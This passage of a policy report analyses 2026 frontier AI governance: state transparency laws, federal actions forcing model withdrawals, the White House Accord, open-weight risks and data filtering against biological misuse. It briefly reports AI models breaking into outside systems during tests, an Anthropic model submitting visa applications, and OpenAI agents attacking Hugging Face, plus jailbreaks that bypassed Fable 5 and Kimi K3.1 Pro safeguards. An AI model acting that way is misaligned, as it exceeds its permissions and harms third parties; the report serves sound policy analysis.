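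Defenders of these laws see them as a first step. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Under this approach, the government trusts companies to manage risk and checks their claims. The law relies more on trust than on checking, because no California agency has the right to test a model. Singer and colleagues also want the state to strengthen its evaluation capacity and ensure it learns of serious incidents.

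OpenAI, which had opposed the 2024 bill, has also called for a stronger law (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). On 7 December 2026 Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, one of several new California bills on AI, some of them aimed at independent oversight of frontier developers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports AB 1 as a clear improvement on SB 53 (*RTFB*, 2026).

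### Private verifiers as a third design

An early draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, with a delay to let the auditing industry grow. The final law dropped this requirement. Outsiders investigated the Hugging Face incident only because OpenAI gave them access, and they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

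Virginia's 2026 study is about a different way to check developers, in which the state would authorise private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to judge whether a company's safeguards meet a standard. The state would supervise a few verifiers instead of examining every model, which suits a government with few AI specialists. The study places no duty on developers, so there is no evidence yet of how well the design would work in Virginia.

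If developers choose and pay the verifiers, the verifiers have a reason to be lenient, as Coglianese and Lazer expect of private auditors generally. Some versions of the idea also give companies that pass some protection from lawsuits. This would do the public little harm in the case of the largest attacks, where liability is a weak deterrent anyway, but for smaller poisonings it could remove a useful deterrent. A verifier without a security clearance also could not judge the answers about nuclear weapons that even Anthropic needed federal help to assess.

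### Attempts to override the states

The federal government could override all these state laws. On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so overriding one would require a court ruling or an act of Congress. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a draft federal bill would suspend state laws on model development for three years.

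As a compromise, OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that Congress write the California, New York and Illinois rules into federal law and then bar the states from making their own (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Developers would keep roughly the duties they have now and would follow one set of rules. But only Congress could then correct weaknesses in those rules, such as the narrow definition of an incident.

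## Washington in 2026: federal control over releases without a statute

Neither California nor New York can stop a developer from releasing a model. In June 2026 the federal government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, although Congress had passed no law for that purpose. Officials then limited an OpenAI release, wrote a secret testing framework and collected safety promises from six companies.

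In June, officials were concerned about hacking, not CBRN weapons. But the next model to alarm them may do so because of its biological capabilities, and unless Congress acts, they will have the same tools to respond.

| Step in 2026 | Who decided | Legal power | Ways to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June: order asking for early access to models | President Trump | General presidential authority; no statute named | Companies may decline, but the order gives them no right to sue |
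| 12 June: licence requirement for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick | Export control law, on a disputed reading | Licence application or lawsuit |
| 26 June: limited release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | None cited | No formal decision to challenge |
| August: testing framework | Agencies named in the June order | The June order | None made public |
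| 29 September: White House Accord | The president and six companies | None; the promises are voluntary | Nothing to appeal, and no penalty for a breach |

### Thirty days of early access

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which carries out electronic spying and protects government networks, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Agencies had the same 60 days to create a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".

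The order rules out any mandatory licence or clearance for new models. The 30-day limit came from political bargaining, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it out of concern for innovation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as White House AI adviser in March, reportedly dropped his opposition after the period was shortened.

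The 30-day period also ends with release to trusted partners, not to the public. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that a model could stay with the government and its chosen partners indefinitely, because the order sets no time limit on that stage and does not define a trusted partner.

The order does not mention CBRN weapons, and a model that was excellent at virology but ordinary at hacking would not be a covered model. The agencies responsible for the work deal with cybersecurity, defence, finance, science policy and technical standards. They do not include the health department or the Department of Energy, whose nuclear specialists helped Anthropic build a classifier, though other agencies can join "as appropriate".

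The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other possible gaps. Major developers could decline to take part, and the review could be too short to find the risks. The order also came with no new money, so it was unclear who would pay for the testing.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model.

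Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", the Miami Herald reported. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The evidence came from researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

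Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including some from other companies, found the same flaws, and that every model tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but anyone with access to the models and Amazon's report could repeat the test. If the result is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they could not already get from other models.

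The government may have been worried about more than the jailbreak. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The same official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which could take a few weeks. On this account, Anthropic's tests did not address all of the government's concerns.

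On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the letter. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused ordinary coding requests more often. Researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong, according to Anthropic.

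The company also promised to give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, let officials test the safeguards, report significant jailbreaks and supply computing power for tests. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, the Commerce Department's decision followed these commitments. The dispute left the government with better access to Anthropic's future models, whatever the quality of the original evidence.

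Nobody outside the negotiations could see what standard Anthropic had to meet. In a letter of 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick who would decide whether to restore access and on what criteria (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether his department had compared Fable 5 with other models. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, later told a House hearing that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

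### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick had sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the two legal grounds, a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security and a rule for exports that carry an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for finding such a risk, but it knows of no precedent for using that risk to justify a licence requirement covering all foreigners worldwide.

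Someone who types a question and reads the answer may not have received an export at all. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the rules control the "release" of technology such as source code, and a user of Fable never sees the model's code or weights. In three advisory opinions from 2009 to 2014, the Commerce Department had told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

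The department could reply that giving access to a model amounts to releasing it, because a rival can ask the model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay doubts this argument would succeed. Under the same rules, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out its source code.

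An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never rule on that question. Without a ruling, the next developer to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty and will probably comply before contesting it.

### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

OpenAI limited a release without receiving a letter like the one sent to Anthropic. Two weeks after that letter, it launched GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that officials had asked for the limited release, and it objects to making such requests a long-term practice. The government approved a broad launch on 8 July.

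GPT-5.6 would have been a good model for officials to examine for biological risk. OpenAI treated all three versions as having "High" capability in biological and chemical risk as well as hacking. It ran classifiers that could pause an answer on either subject while a larger model reviewed the conversation. But OpenAI linked the restricted launch to what it called the "cyber Executive Order framework", and did not say in its announcement whether officials had used the delay to test the biological safeguards.

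The agencies finished that framework in early August, and the White House declined to publish it. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), outsiders cannot find out which abilities bring a model under review, what happens when the 30 days run out, or how officials chose the roughly 100 organisations that have early access. A developer that thinks a decision is wrong has no published way to contest it.

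Public information therefore does not show whether the framework includes any CBRN testing. The executive order called only for tests of hacking ability, though officials may have added more. CAISI's separate agreements with developers cover biology and chemistry, so the government may be testing for these dangers even if the framework omits them. De Mooy adds that the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments days after the June order, though CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 still appeared in July.

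Publishing the framework might not settle much on its own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for a federal law, warns that there is still no agreed way to evaluate CBRN capability. A regulator would have to choose a test before it could tell developers which result triggers a review.

### If the danger were biological

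The executive order's early-access arrangement would not apply to a new model that is no better than its rivals at hacking but seems to give beginners substantial help with dangerous biology. Officials would depend on CAISI's agreement with the developer, or on a promise like the one Anthropic made in June, which is broad enough to include biology but binds only Anthropic.

The Commerce Department could still send a letter, and its legal position would be stronger in one way. Export control law lets it privately require a licence for activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction, as Just Security notes. The *Harvard Law Review* essay also considers law professor Alan Rozenshtein's theory that a model's answer is itself controlled technology if it contains information necessary to make a controlled item. The theory fits biology and chemistry fairly well because export rules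 already cover many pathogens, toxins and chemicals. However, those rules generally exempt published information, and a model may help largely by finding and explaining published papers.

Export law also targets foreigners, but the next attacker may be American. Anthropic's shutdown protected against domestic misuse only by accident, because the company could not tell which customers were foreign. A developer that had verified its customers' nationality could comply with the same letter and still serve an American citizen planning an attack.

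Evidence about biology would be much harder to judge than evidence about hacking. Testers can check a hacking claim relatively quickly by running the same prompt on other models and seeing whether the resulting code works. They cannot check a claim about biology that way, and a laboratory trial like Hong and colleagues' takes far longer than 30 days. Officials would have to rely on benchmarks and red-teaming, so they might withdraw a model that biologists were using safely, or leave a dangerous one on sale because the results were ambiguous.

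A short delay would also achieve less, because a few weeks are enough to fix serious software flaws but not to prepare defences against a disease. The developer would need the delay mainly to strengthen its own safeguards, which can take months. An official who withdrew the model would have to say what improvement would allow its return, or the restriction could last indefinitely.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a scale for scoring jailbreaks, which might help with part of this. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. They designed the scale for hacking, but the first criterion is close to uplift. Officials could use a biological version to decide which jailbreaks deserve an urgent response, provided that someone had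 already measured what the model adds without its safeguards.

### Four layers of promises

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI, came after several companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. Trump signed it on 29 September with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

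- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use. The Accord names biosecurity and chemical threats here, alongside cybersecurity.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

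The named risks do not include radiological or nuclear weapons. Amazon, which found in its own trial that a model gave material help with radiological plans, is not a signatory.

The second layer addresses a failure that has already happened. Anthropic's biological classifiers were off for eleven months on the platforms its contractors used. A team whose only job was to confirm that safeguards were running might have noticed, and so might an outside auditor if Anthropic had thought to include those platforms in the audit.

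The companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices, and the Accord creates no regulatory requirement. An auditor would therefore judge a company's controls against rules the company had helped to write, and could find that the controls worked as designed without asking whether the remaining biological risk was acceptable. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves.

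Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start", while Sacks, who had not signed but was advising Trump, praised the companies for accepting responsibility. The Accord leaves room for later laws or regulations.

The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to hold a board committee meeting. The timetable is supposed to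 cover biosecurity as well as cybersecurity, according to CFi.CN's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

The audits themselves have no due date, so a company could meet every deadline before an outsider had examined any biological safeguard. It will also hire its auditor up to a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to apply.

Standards might eventually come from the industry itself. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may allow the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security. Such a body could make companies' biological tests comparable, which individual audits would not. With the intelligence director in charge, the standards could also draw on classified knowledge of CBRN threats.

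The task force has also begun to ask for incident reports. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). A duty to report unexpected model behaviour would not necessarily cover users who ask for help with a pathogen.

Federal prosecutors may give the promises some indirect legal force. On 3 December the Justice Department issued guidance for judging how well companies control the AI they develop or use, and officials highlighted independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026). A company under investigation might therefore benefit from having hired a serious auditor. That is a reason to take the third layer seriously, though prosecutors usually act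 after the harm has occurred.

### Acting fast and acting arbitrarily

The first argument for what Washington did is that it had no alternative. Mythos's hacking ability became public in April, and Congress had given no agency the power to review such a model. If the fears about Fable 5 had been correct, waiting for a statute would have left a dangerous tool available to anyone for months. The government acted within three days of the release, faster than most regulators could. That speed might matter more for a model that could help someone cause an epidemic than it did in June.

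Even critics accept part of this. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. Transformer accepts that private companies should not decide what risks society bears. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

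The objection to secret criteria is that nobody can tell a justified restriction from a political one. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Defense Department since February, when the department labelled the company a "supply chain risk" for refusing to drop contract limits on using Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to the Brennan Center, a federal judge found that label an unconstitutional abuse of power. Allies of the administration deny that the dispute influenced the June letter, and they may be right, but they cannot show it without published standards.

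Officials could also abuse their control over early access. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election and withholding it from the Democrats. In biology, officials could favour one vaccine company or university over another. Just Security's essay argues that the largest developers have little reason to object, because they help design the framework and choose the partners while smaller rivals are left out.

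The government can publish its rules without revealing its tests. De Mooy points out that it has long published the technical thresholds in export controls, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. For a biological rule, officials could likewise publish the degree of uplift that triggers a review and who makes the decision, but keep the test questions and threat intelligence secret.

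De Mooy also wants a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a named legal power and give reasons. This would keep a long review from becoming an undeclared ban, but it suits hacking risks better than biological ones, where the deadline could pass before anyone had good evidence. The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with disclosure and court review required. Some bills in Congress would create such a power. Officials could then limit a worrying model to vetted users while a trial ran, but would have to justify each extension to a judge.

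## Open-weight models: developers lose control after release

The US government was able to make Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 because they ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. Such an order would achieve little against an open-weight model. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, alter them and run them on private hardware. Neither the developer nor a government can recall the copies.

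### Which duties end on the day of release

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists four things a developer can do only while it keeps the weights private: update the safety filters, revoke access, monitor use and shut the model down. The same reasoning underlies the table's entries for all twelve mitigation duties.

| Duty | Before the weights are public | Afterwards |
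|---|---|---|
| Model the threat | Guides the tests and the release decision | Guides only later models and public warnings |
| Set the capability threshold | Can stop the release | Applies only to the next model |
| Test the model | Results can lead to changes | Anyone can test it, but nobody can fix every copy |
| Build safeguards | Developer can filter training data and train refusals | Users can remove refusals and run the model without classifiers |
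| Vet users | Developer can vet them | Ends, except where a hosting company vets its own customers |
| Monitor use | Developer holds the logs | Ends for private copies; hosts can monitor their own services |
| Secure the weights | Prevents early theft | Ends |
| Report incidents | Developer can find them in its logs | Depends on hosts, researchers and victims |
| Decide on release | Developer can delay or refuse | Nobody can reverse the decision |
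| Verify what the developer did | Outsiders need the developer's cooperation | Outsiders can test the weights freely, but still cannot see the training data |
| Investigate suspects | Police can ask the developer for logs | The only logs may be on the suspect's computer |
| Punish | Courts can penalise attackers and careless developers | The same, but a penalty does not remove any copies |

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer see misuse and respond the same day, which removes a strong argument for relying on developers. Liability also becomes weaker, because victims would struggle to prove that a particular model helped an attacker who ran it privately.

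Developers of open-weight models can influence misuse only before release, mainly by testing the model, leaving dangerous material out of the training data and deciding whether to publish. Anthropic could switch its missing classifiers back on after eleven months, but a developer that finds a similar mistake in a model it has already published can correct it only in later models.

Before release, developers therefore have to test what an attacker could turn the model into, as well as the model itself. Zhang reports that OpenAI assessed how well its open-weight gpt-oss models would resist tampering before releasing them in August 2025. On questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, the larger model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's own closed frontier model. OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities, and went ahead. Other companies'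 open models already performed about as well.

Zhang also wants developers to state beforehand which attackers they have in mind, using six attributes that include prior knowledge, money and time. A model might be safe to publish if the only worry is an untrained person with a week, but unsafe if the attacker has a biology degree and a year. A developer that leaves this vague can't revise its assumption after release.

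### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The most capable open-weight model in late 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot launched it on its own apps in October and published the weights on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

Moonshot noticed that the model got better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the skill to security material in two of the later stages of training, then removed that material and kept the general coding tasks.

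Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. On Moonshot's private test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81 per cent of the tasks and the uncut version solved 90.5 per cent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

The removal therefore roughly doubled the share of tasks the model failed, but left it far more capable than its predecessor. One likely reason is that K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3, so cutting material from later training stages could not remove what K3 had already learned. Hacking also takes similar skills to ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted the model to keep.

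Few developers publish this kind of comparison, and it would be just as useful for biology. However, in describing the announcement, Maier does not mention any removal of biological or chemical material or any test of the model's abilities in either field.

Researchers at FAR.AI, the nonprofit that leads the European Commission's CBRN contract, published tests of the model's safeguards five days after the weights were due. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3 per cent of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4 per cent when the researchers used one simple technique, which they could reuse without changes.

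These figures measure how often the model helped, not whether its help would make a difference in a laboratory. Still, Moonshot had evidently trained the model to refuse, and that training gives almost no protection against someone who knows the technique. The developer of a closed model could add a classifier the next day. Moonshot can do that on its own service, but not on copies that people have downloaded.

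### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models determines how long a dangerous ability stays behind a developer's safeguards before a similar ability becomes free to download. Estimates differ with the method:

| Estimate | Method | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average since January on an index that combines many benchmarks | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks on networks | 4 to 7 months |
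| *How far behind are open models?* (2026) | When an open model first reaches a score that a closed model had already reached, on 17 benchmarks | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

These estimates put open models four to ten months behind closed ones. Epoch AI and UK AISI made theirs before Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro.

Public tests probably overstate how capable open models are, because developers can tune a model to a test they have seen. The split in *How far behind are open models?* fits CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was further behind than its developer's chosen benchmarks suggested.

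For hacking, the delay before an open-weight model matches a closed one is now fairly clear. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found that the two models performed about equally well on three new simulated networks. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, five months before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. UK AISI treats the gap as advance notice of when an ability will be available without the protections that closed developers can apply.

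None of these estimates measures biology separately. The gpt-oss results suggest that open models were already close to closed ones on biological troubleshooting in 2025, so a government would be unwise to count on a longer delay in biology. Five months is also too short to prepare defences against a disease.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Users can easily undo refusal training, so researchers have looked for safeguards that last. The leading candidate is to keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

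O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They first searched the training documents for a list of worrying biological terms. In the strictest version, they discarded every document with at least two of these terms, about 8 per cent of the main training set. In a milder version, a classifier checked some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

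The filtered models did no better than chance on one set of questions about potentially dangerous biology, in which they could not compare the possible answers, but they matched the unfiltered model on other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models further on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text to try to restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Further training on unrelated text also failed to restore the knowledge, although it quickly weakened the other safeguards.

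The study by O'Brien and colleagues is the best evidence that an open-weight developer can do something lasting about biological misuse. But a model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that someone supplies, for example through a search tool. The researchers reply that a person with such a tool could read the same pages without the model. This is only partly reassuring, because the model might also explain the pages to a beginner. In their tests, an additional safeguard stopped the models from using supplied information, but no combination of safeguards stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the information.

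Ten thousand steps is also not much training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such attack would need about $50 of computing time. The data may cost more. O'Brien and colleagues say the harmless stand-in dataset and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and they think a truly dangerous dataset could be harder to assemble. An attacker also needs some skill in machine learning, so the filter is more of an obstacle to a beginner than to a trained team.

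Maiwald and colleagues, who include researchers from UK AISI and SecureBio, ran a similar experiment on protein models rather than text models. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting how mutations affect those proteins, at least in the two largest sizes, and hardly affected their performance on other proteins. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost ability for at most about $80 of computing time. The filter's effect and the cost of undoing it both grew with model size, which is encouraging, but $80 is a very low cost to start from.

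Three other papers bear on whether filtering could become a standard duty:

- A model that knows nothing about a subject may be worse at recognising requests it should refuse. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that removing individual words or parts of words, instead of whole documents, avoided this problem. Models filtered in this way were easier to train to refuse dangerous biology questions.
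- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering and actively suppressed a subject while the model was learning everything else. Relearning it then took over 20 times as much text as after filtering alone. They used ordinary medical text and a model with a billion parameters, so the method has yet to prove itself at the size of K3.1 Pro.
- *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) re-examined the *Deep Ignorance* models. Rearranging some of the parameters, without changing the model's answers, was enough to make an unfiltered model slower to retrain than a filtered one. The original gap may therefore not be due only to the missing knowledge.

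A developer could prove that it removed every listed document from its training data and still publish a model that someone can quickly retrain to recover the dangerous knowledge. A regulator's rule should therefore require an independent evaluator to try to restore that knowledge and to report how much data, money and skill it took.

All of this evidence comes from small models, and from questions or predictions rather than experiments with people in laboratories. Nobody has shown how much filtering reduces uplift from a model with trillions of parameters, which may be able to work out some of the missing knowledge from the biology left in its training data.

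### The weakest available model

One developer's safeguards protect the public only if an attacker cannot get the same help elsewhere. Suppose each of ten equally capable models would raise a beginner's chance of completing some dangerous task from 2 per cent to 6 per cent. Nine have perfect safeguards and the tenth has none. A determined beginner will use the tenth, so the chance is 6 per cent, the same as if none of the models had safeguards.

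The nine developers' safeguards still help against users who are not determined. Someone who picks a model at random and gives up if it refuses succeeds 2.4 per cent of the time on average. But improving those safeguards does not stop a determined user, who tries another model and is probably more dangerous. For example, when Claude refused requests from the operators of the chikungunya platform, they sent those requests to a competitor's model.

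The argument assumes that all ten models are equally capable. If the tenth raises the chance only to 3 per cent, the safeguards on the other nine have removed three of the four percentage points that AI could have added. The gap between open and closed models therefore matters. While the best models are closed and well guarded, a determined user has to settle for an open model that lags behind them or spend time attacking the safeguards.

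The tenth model may also be harder to use. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Most people would have to rent servers or go through a hosting company, which creates records and gives someone a chance to notice. Smaller open models avoid this problem but are generally less capable. A user who tries several guarded models before finding the tenth may also have set off warnings.

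Developers can use the same argument to justify a release. If an equally capable model is already free to download, publishing another adds little risk. Moonshot says it aims not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights. Constantin reports that, by Moonshot's own figures, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 per cent on the hacking test, higher than K3.1 Pro. On that measure, the cuts took little away from an attacker, who could use DeepSeek's model instead.

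Moonshot also defends the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with closed models that had been public for at least three months. This comparison is much weaker, because people can use a closed model's abilities only through the company's classifiers and monitoring, whereas they can run a downloaded model without either. If developers applied this rule to biology, each closed release would justify releasing an equally capable model without safeguards a few months later.

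### The case for openness

Open weights have benefits, including some for safety. A hospital can run a model without sending patients' records to another company. Researchers can study how a model works inside, so others can test and dispute O'Brien and colleagues' results. CAISI could assess Chinese models without asking permission. Open weights also prevent a few companies, or the governments that can pressure them, from deciding who may use advanced AI.

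Defenders also use open-weight models. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July.

This argument applies only partly to biology. A vaccine researcher whom a closed model wrongly refuses could use an open one without any company's approval. But finding a weakness in the human immune system does not provide a way to fix it.

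The economic benefits are harder to measure. Özcan and colleagues cite estimates that open science adds €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the European Union's economy, but acknowledge that there are few studies of open-weight AI itself. Most of these benefits do not depend on a model containing information about how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so filtering it out would preserve them, except for biologists who need that information.

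### What regulators could do

Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness rather than a simple choice between open and closed, with a developer allowed to open a model further as tests show that the risk is manageable. In a simple version, a developer could publish a model freely if an altered copy gave no material uplift. It would have to filter a riskier model and show that the filter lasts. It could offer the most dangerous models only through a monitored service.

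Some training methods would make this easier. Maiwald and colleagues describe work on confining dangerous knowledge to a small part of a model, which can then be removed. The developer could publish the reduced model and offer the full one to vetted scientists through trusted access.

The case for involving a regulator in the decision to publish weights is among the strongest for any of the twelve duties, because nobody can undo publication. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A regulator would need time to test a model before its weights are published. Moonshot scheduled publication of the weights for 11 or 12 days after launching each of its last two models, and UK AISI and CAISI used the first of these periods to test Kimi K3's hacking ability. That is enough time for benchmarks, but it leaves little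 time for a serious attempt to undo a biological filter.

Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Regulators would therefore have to decide how much uncertainty to accept, because demanding proof of safety would block nearly every release, while waiting for proof of danger could mean acting too late.

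Hosting services could take over some of the duties that the developer can no longer perform. A company that runs K3.1 Pro for customers can vet them, keep logs and add classifiers, as Anthropic does for Claude. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's licence already requires certain hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, though it exempts companies that run the model for internal use. A law could go further and require every large host in its jurisdiction to have biological safeguards.

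Such duties would work best for very large models, which few people can run themselves. They would not cover smaller models run on private computers, or hosts in other countries. Licence terms alone are weak, since people have reportedly used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes that the licence forbade. Platforms such as Hugging Face, which distribute weights without running them, could refuse to carry a dangerous model, but copies would spread in other ways.

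The strongest open-weight developers are Chinese, so an American or European rule on releases would not affect the most capable downloadable models unless China adopted a similar rule. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues find that they focus on content, intellectual property and users' rights.

China might agree to more, since in October 2026 it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding software flaws. A similar rule for biology would have to specify whether publishing a model's weights counts as an export. An agreement would need to bind only a handful of companies, and no government gains from making a pandemic easier to start. But the White House has accused Moonshot of using banned American chips, and the US and China would each suspect the other of keeping unfiltered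 versions of its models for itself. A shared test for biological risk before weights are published is a more realistic first step than a treaty.

All three approaches would take time, and people already have copies of the current models. Governments therefore also need to strengthen controls on the physical supplies an attacker must obtain, because those controls apply whichever model the attacker used.

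## DNA synthesis, biological design tools and chemical supplies: duties beyond the large AI developer

An AI model can give an attacker instructions, but the materials and equipment for a weapon usually have to come from a supplier. Suppliers know who placed an order, what it contained and where it went, which AI developers and regulators do not. Officials can also inspect suppliers' premises and stock, so suppliers are easier to regulate than a model that people have already downloaded.

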